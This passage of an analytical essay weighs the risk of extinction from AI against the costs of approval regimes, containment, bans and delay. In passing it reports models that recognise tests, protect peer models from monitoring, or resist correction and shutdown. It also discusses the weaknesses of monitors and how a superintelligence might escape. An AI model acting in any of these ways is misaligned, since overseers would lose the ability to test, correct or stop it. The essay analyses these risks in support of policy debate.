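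Wilkinson admits this is very counterintuitive, but argues that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are a good reason to take a 1% risk from AI more seriously than our intuitions suggest, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone should care about a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance.

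Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let remote events, even in ancient Egypt, affect which of two present-day options is better. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines one of Wilkinson's arguments and Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant places, and finds neither persuasive. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares decision theory to classical mechanics, which works well for objects of ordinary size and speed but fails at the extremes. If that is right, we can rely on expected value when the probability of catastrophe is 5% without having to rely on it when the probability is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

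### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Monton argues that people who always maximise expected value can end up poor and close to death, chasing prizes they will almost certainly never win. We live only once, and we don't get enough chances for such gambles to pay off. If Pascal accepted the mugger's offer every second for 80 years, his chance of ever being paid would still be only about one in four million.

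Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of many people. If enough people take independent long shots, some will succeed. This argument works for charities that fund many different projects, but less well for extinction, because everyone is trying to affect the same outcome.

Anyone who ignores sufficiently small probabilities has to set a threshold somewhere. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet, a mathematician of the same period, chose one in 144,768. Monton sets the threshold at one in two quadrillion but thinks people may reasonably differ.

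A simple rule of ignoring any probability below some threshold can't work, because we can divide any outcome into less likely ones. A 5% chance of extinction consists of millions of more specific possibilities, each with its own date and cause. If each falls below the threshold, a person who follows the rule ignores the entire 5%. Barrington (2022) adds in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who ignores a small risk has no reason to prefer a much smaller one, or to mind if the possible harm becomes much worse.

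Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and, except to break ties, ignores a tail at each end with a total probability equal to the threshold. Pruss (2022) similarly suggests replacing extreme values with less extreme ones. With these methods, we can dismiss the mugger, whose fantastic reward lies far out in the tail, but not the action that cuts a 5% risk by one millionth. Extinction has a probability of about 5% whether or not anyone takes the action, so it is well inside the range that counts, and so is the small difference between the two options. To dismiss the action, we would have to apply the threshold to the *difference* it makes, which tail discounting doesn't do.

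Applying the threshold to the difference each person makes would also rule out many worthwhile joint efforts. Each of the 1,000 researchers lowers the risk by one in 200,000, which is below Condorcet's threshold, so none of them would do the work, though together they could lower the risk by half a percentage point. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) considers this "no difference" objection among others, and argues that discounting small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for giving priority to the far future.

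One problem with tail discounting is that, close to the threshold, a tiny change in probability can matter more than any change in what is at stake. A prize of 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would count for less than a single life with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads either to fanatical verdicts of its own or to circular preferences. These are serious objections to discounting as a complete theory, but it is fine as a rule of thumb for dealing with strangers who claim magic powers.

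### Unlikely, uncertain, or equally likely to backfire

Bengio distinguishes "uncertain" from "unlikely", which answers people who argue that we should ignore extinction scenarios because they are so uncertain. The first atomic bomb test, in 1945, illustrates the distinction. Physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the danger was uncertain until their calculations showed it to be extremely unlikely. Nobody has done comparable calculations for superintelligence. The mugger's threat, by contrast, is unlikely from the start, and there is nothing useful to investigate.

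Uncertainty is a bigger problem for estimating the effect of a small action than for estimating the total risk. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that our evidence is sometimes too coarse to support very small probabilities, which can be a good reason to round them down to zero. Someone can reasonably think that the risk from AI is nearer 5% than 0.01%, but it is much harder to justify the belief that a particular donation lowers it by 5 in 100 million rather than 5 in 100 billion.

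It may be hard to know whether an action lowers the risk at all. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post asked why paying the mugger should make mass murder less likely rather than more. One pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause a disaster in some other world but might just as easily prevent one, so nobody worries about it. Another replied that people do what they say they will more often than chance would predict, which would be enough to favor paying when the stakes are so large.

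With AI too, an action meant to reduce the danger could increase it. Nielsen warns that making AI more obedient could do this. Suppose there is a 51% chance that the action in the example cuts the risk by one millionth and a 49% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The expected benefit falls from 400 lives to 8. If the odds are even, it falls to zero. Saving 8 lives would still be worth $1 million, but the result now depends almost entirely on a two-point difference that nobody can measure. This is a good reason to prefer actions whose effect on the risk has a clear direction, such as finding out whether a model resists shutdown, over plans that could either raise or lower it.

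### Where the charge applies

The probabilities in this debate cover an enormous range:

| Probability | Example |
|---|---|
| 5% | Disaster from AI, according to the median AI researcher |
| 0.38% | Extinction from AI, according to the median superforecaster |
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon's threshold, and the upper limit of LeCun's estimate |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet's threshold |
| 1 in 200,000 | The reduction from each of 1,000 researchers |
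| 1 in 20 million | The reduction from a seat belt on one trip, or from cutting a 5% risk by a millionth |
| 1 in 60 million | One vote deciding an American presidential election |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton's threshold |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | Pascal's estimate in Bostrom's dialogue |

The Pascal's wager objection doesn't justify dismissing the total risk if its probability is above about one in 10,000. Even Buffon's threshold, which is far too high for most purposes, wouldn't let anyone ignore a risk that large. Nearly all the published estimates are in this range, apart from those of confident sceptics such as LeCun and Huang. The argument that Hinton and Bengio actually make also relies on a probability in this range.

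The Pascal's wager objection usually fails against a single action that changes the risk by between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, if the action is part of a larger effort, probably helps more than it harms, and is worthwhile for people now alive. The objection gets stronger as the change in risk shrinks below that range, because nobody can estimate such small effects or be confident of their direction. At one in a quadrillion or less, an argument that depends on astronomical numbers of future people is close enough to Pascal's mugging that we should reject it, though philosophers still disagree about exactly why.

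## What would great caution require, and what would it cost?

Hinton and Bengio support measures as mild as outside testing of AI models and as drastic as a ban on superintelligence. A ban could lead to a great many deaths if superintelligence would have cured diseases.

### Approval before release

Hinton wants governments to treat advanced AI models as they treat new drugs. US lawmakers responded well to the comparison at a closed briefing in September 2026, according to Ma. Hinton also said the government must have independent evaluators to test models. He compared regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, because the purpose of regulation "is not to stop people developing things".

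A new drug does no harm until somebody takes it, but an AI model can do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. An approval system for AI would therefore have to start earlier than one for drugs, before developers connected a model to the internet or used it for their own work.

Trials also reveal less about AI than about drugs. If a drug seriously harms none of 3,000 patients, statisticians can be 95% confident that it harms fewer than about one in 1,000. An AI agent that passed 3,000 tests would have an equally good record, but it might then do millions of tasks a day. Approval trials would catch models that often misbehave, but could miss one that rarely misbehaves or that recognises the tests.

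The United States has no such system, and Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to act. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to voluntary safety measures without formal enforcement, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). On 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors would provide some independent checking, but a voluntary accord can't force a company to hold back a model that fails.

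### AI that cares, and AI without goals

Hinton doubts that people could dominate a superintelligence, so he wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts" that make it want to protect people. In 2025 he said that most AIs with these instincts wouldn't want to lose them "because they don't want us to die", as Rogelberg reports. Bostrom's point about goals would then benefit people, since an AI that cared about them would have a reason to resist any change that made it stop caring.

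A maternal AI would have the same reason to resist correction if developers got the instinct slightly wrong. Mothers also overrule their children, often rightly, so it might not accept being switched off. And if only "most" such AIs would keep the instinct, a few might lose it. Nobody yet knows how to instil such care reliably. Anthropic's success in training models on the reasons for good behaviour is encouraging, but those models are far less capable than the ones Hinton has in mind.

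Bengio would rather build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. Current models learn to imitate people and then to please them, which he compares to training an actor. A Scientist AI would be more like a psychologist. If a job applicant says "I agree with you", the system would record only that the applicant *said* so, then weigh possible explanations, including that the applicant just wanted the job. Its answers would be estimates of what is true rather than predictions of what a person would say.

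A Scientist AI could act as a guard for ordinary agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high. Predicting harm doesn't require any goals, so the guard would have no reason to protect the agent it monitors. That would be an advantage over using one agent to watch another, given the experiments in which models protected their peers.

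The guard would still make mistakes. Suppose that 10 of every million actions are dangerous, and that the guard catches 99% of these but also blocks 0.1% of harmless actions. It would miss only one dangerous action in every 10 million, but would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. People who had to review all the blocked actions might soon start approving them without looking.

Bengio accepts that people could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve something and acting on the answers. He also thinks companies' survival depends on building agents, so he doesn't expect to persuade them not to and wants regulation as well. The Scientist AI is still a research project. In September 2026, Canada and Germany gave LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop it, C$300 million (about US$216 million), according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer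 Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).

### Keeping dangerous models contained

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would also keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. In the meantime, the scientists want companies to isolate these models, for example by disconnecting them from the internet. They warned that future incidents will be "far more damaging" without changes, according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026).

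LeCun didn't sign. According to Reuters, he argues that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential risk. But that is a good reason to support the standards, which would require better engineering. Even someone who thinks AI has no chance of causing extinction should want to stop it from hacking strangers' computers.

Isolation would make some tests slower and less realistic, because a model couldn't use live websites. Isolation would protect people only until the company released the model. The proposed body doesn't exist yet, and governments disagree about whether they need new rules. A few days before the letter, Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said its AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI.

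### Bans and treaties

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the letter, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. CyberScoop reported that the signatories include both Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

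Hinton signed too, which fits his remark about steering wheels and brakes if the ban covers only superintelligence and lets other AI development continue. But the conditions for lifting the ban are demanding. Leading researchers can't agree whether today's systems are dangerous, so a consensus that superintelligence is safe might take decades to form, even if it were safe.

The statement has no legal force. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) argued that the bill's definition is far too broad. The bill hasn't become law, and Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds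 better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

A ban in one country wouldn't stop other countries, so Bengio also wants treaties like those on nuclear weapons. A treaty needs a common interest and a way to check compliance. He thinks avoiding extinction is enough of a common interest, but that checking is harder because software is easy to copy and hide. The advanced chips that run it are easier to track, since only a few companies can make them, and manufacturers might be able to design chips that run only approved code.

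Bengio admits that this could fail if someone found a much cheaper way to train AI. Suppose training a superintelligence took $1 billion worth of chips today, and the cost halved every year. In ten years it would take about $1 million worth, and inspectors would have to watch thousands of organisations instead of a few dozen.

A narrower treaty could ban particular dangers, such as AI that copies itself without human intervention. Two hundred experts asked for international "red lines" of this kind, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. No treaty yet restricts the development of superintelligence.

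### A principle that forbids everything

Sunstein's main objection to a strong precautionary principle, in *The Paralyzing Principle*, is that it forbids every option. If every action must first be shown to be safe, regulators can't approve a new drug, because it might harm patients, but they can't delay it either, because patients might die waiting. The principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

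The objection applies to a ban on superintelligence. Building it might kill everyone, but a ban would leave people to die of diseases it might have cured. In his 2025 talk, Bengio said the principle is right for cases like AI, where the harm could be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. He compared AI to deliberately changing the climate (geoengineering), which people avoid because they can't predict the results well enough. But avoiding it leaves people exposed to more global warming, so his example also illustrates Sunstein's point.

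Bengio gives a better reply in his 2024 post, where he writes that any rational decision has to weigh "both the pros and the cons". This answers Sunstein but gives up the strong principle, so anyone who wants to delay superintelligence has to estimate the downsides of delay.

### What a year's delay would cost

About 60 million people, or 0.75% of humanity, die each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would immediately end all death. If every present life counts equally, delaying it by a year would be as bad as a 0.75% chance of extinction. The delay would therefore do as much good as harm if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points.

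This assumption is very generous to AI. Many people die of diseases that already have cheap treatments, or in wars and accidents, and new medicines would still need trials and factories. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would break even if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by 0.075 percentage points.

| Risk of extinction without a delay | Share of the risk a year's delay must remove, if AI would end all death | The same, if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
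|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | More than all of it | 15% |
| 1% | 75% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 3.75% | 0.4% |

The figures in the last column would be lower still if AI cured diseases but didn't stop ageing. Most of the people it saved would be old and might gain 10 years each, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. A year's delay would then break even at about 0.02 points. Counting future generations would also favour delay. But AI might make life much better as well as longer, or protect people from other disasters, and either would weaken the case for delay.

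Bengio tells people who want to hurry that we could "find the cure for cancer a bit later" and spend the time making AI safe. He adds that doubling life expectancy isn't worth much if we risk everyone's death. That goes too far, since a patient might reasonably accept some risk of death for a chance to live twice as long. But it is a good argument for waiting if the risk is falling fast enough. Bengio also notes that many opponents of delay are rich and stand to profit from speed. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but the 60 million deaths each year count against delay no matter who points them out.

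### Bostrom's case for hurrying, then pausing

Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to make people worry about superintelligence, now argues that it may be worth a very large risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building it at once would therefore give people longer lives on average than never building it, as long as the risk of extinction, *x*, satisfies

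(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. That figure is so high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Comparing "now" with "never" leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. When Bostrom adds it, the best delay depends on how large the risk is and how quickly safety research reduces it. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

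| Risk at the start | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

These are proportional falls, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk to 18%. Waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as the yearly fall in risk, in percentage points, is larger than the percentage of people who die that year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

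That seems recklessly high, and part of the reason is a simplification. The model assumes everyone has the same one in 40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year, to match a life expectancy of 40 years. But most people die old, and the actual share who die each year is 0.75%. With that figure, by the same reasoning, it would be best to wait until the risk fell to 6% or 7%. Starting from 20%, that would take about a decade instead of eight months. A society facing a 5% risk would still launch at once, unless safety was improving faster than 10% a year.

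The results also depend on counting only people alive now. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be best if future people count too. He says *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out other important factors and doesn't imply any particular policy. In the online discussion of the paper, one reply to critics was that voters and governments usually care about an even narrower group, the present people of their own country. This reply describes how voters and governments behave but doesn't justify it.

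Bostrom expects old, sick and poor people to gain most from hurrying, because they have the least to lose, but not all of them want to hurry. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström writes that at 58 he worries about AI killing him before he reaches 65, and that he finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent".

Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely. Researchers could learn much more from a finished system than from its predecessors, so a few months at that stage might be worth years of earlier work. This is sensible if the danger begins with wide use, but several of the incidents in 2026 happened during testing, and a superintelligence might escape during the pause. The developer would also need to be far enough ahead of its competitors to pause, and Bostrom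 puts the current lead at a few months at most.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, the economist who estimated how much to spend on AI safety, reaches more cautious conclusions when AI brings wealth but not longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that each year of using AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% risk of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. The 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gain, so using AI is worthwhile. If the risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and people should stop at once.

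As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop even if the risk is 1% a year. The right time to stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, they should carry on for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have taken a total risk of one in three. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

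In a second model, AI carries a single risk of extinction, and the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year. Jones finds the highest risk worth taking:

| Value of each doubling of consumption | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited wealth at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

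In the last two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much money can improve a life. Halving the death rate justifies a far larger risk, since living longer directly offsets a risk of dying early. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that medicine, rather than wealth, is the strongest reason to accept a large risk.

But Jones, like Bostrom in his simplest model, compares using AI with never using it. If people could get the same medical advances later from a safer AI, or from narrower systems that couldn't take over, they would have much less reason to accept a risk of 25% or 30%. Jones points out that delaying AI until it is safer may be best. In 2024, Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* added pauses to the model, and a later correction to its code showed that a pause is worthwhile in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction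 as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think it is worse and would accept less risk.

### Rivals, surveillance and concentrated power

A careful country that slows down might lose its lead to a less careful one. Suppose that racing ahead would raise the risk of extinction from 5% to 10% but lower the risk of domination by a hostile power from 50% to 30%. Racing would then add 5 percentage points of extinction risk and remove 20 points of domination risk, so it would be worthwhile only if domination were at least a quarter as bad as extinction.

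Bengio takes the threat of AI-powered dictatorship seriously, but replies that an AI out of control "would not respect any border", so China and the United States share an interest in preventing loss of control. He suggests they could cooperate on research that makes AI safer without making it more powerful. He worries that leaders will prepare for the familiar danger of a foreign enemy and dismiss loss of control as speculation. But a shared interest doesn't guarantee cooperation, because each side might secretly continue development while hoping the other had stopped.

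A ban could create new dangers. Bostrom warns that enforcing it might require a powerful system of control, which could push the world towards totalitarian government. If the ban exempted national security, AI work might move to the military, where outsiders would have less oversight. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so AI would advance more suddenly when the pause ended. And a temporary ban might become permanent, which would be a great loss if superintelligence could be made safe.

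Bengio replies that continuing AI development could also concentrate power, because a few companies or countries with a safe superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else. He would require AI companies to include independent scientists and representatives of the public on their boards, and would share AI's benefits with poorer countries in return for their support for a treaty. These measures would help limit abuses by companies, but they offer less protection against a government that misused its power to inspect computers.

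### The harms AI already does

Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now, such as discrimination and the spread of false information. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites a 2023 Guardian headline that called doomsday warnings "a distraction". Some critics have asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe for this reason. He replies that nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet so that people will pay more attention to child labour. He also argues that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms both want governments to regulate AI, and that their quarrel mostly helps companies that don't want regulation.

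In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about AI's catastrophic risks didn't make participants less worried about its present ones (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). This is good evidence about public opinion, but a regulator with a small staff might still have to choose between investigating biased hiring software and testing for loss of control. Measures such as independent audits and incident reports would help with both.

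### Which measures need a high probability?

Isolating models that can hack, reporting incidents and hiring outside auditors are worthwhile even if the risk of extinction is negligible, because they also prevent ordinary crime and accidents. Research is similarly easy to justify. If Canada and Germany valued the lives of their 125 million people at $10 million each, their grant to LawZero would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk of extinction by about one in six million.

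An approval system would delay useful products, so justifying one takes a somewhat higher probability of catastrophe. To justify delaying superintelligence by three months, the system would have to reduce the risk by about 0.19 percentage points if AI would end all death, or 0.02 points if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, that means removing about a fifth of it in the first case and a fiftieth in the second. Removing a fifth would take much better tests than developers have now.

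A ten-year ban is much harder to justify. If superintelligence would end all death, the ban would have to reduce the risk by about 7.5 percentage points, so someone who put the risk at 5% should oppose it even if it worked perfectly. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the ban would need to reduce the risk by about 0.75 percentage points, and the same person could support it if it removed 15% of the risk. The ban could do that only if most countries complied and researchers used the time well. These figures count only the lives of people alive today. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a ban, while counting lost growth or the danger of surveillance would weaken it.

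Preparing for a ban would cost far less than imposing one. Governments could start tracking advanced chips and negotiating how to inspect data centres before deciding whether to ban anything. Bengio points out that treaties and regulators can take years or decades to set up, and nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive. A government that waited for proof of danger before preparing might not have enough time left to impose a ban.
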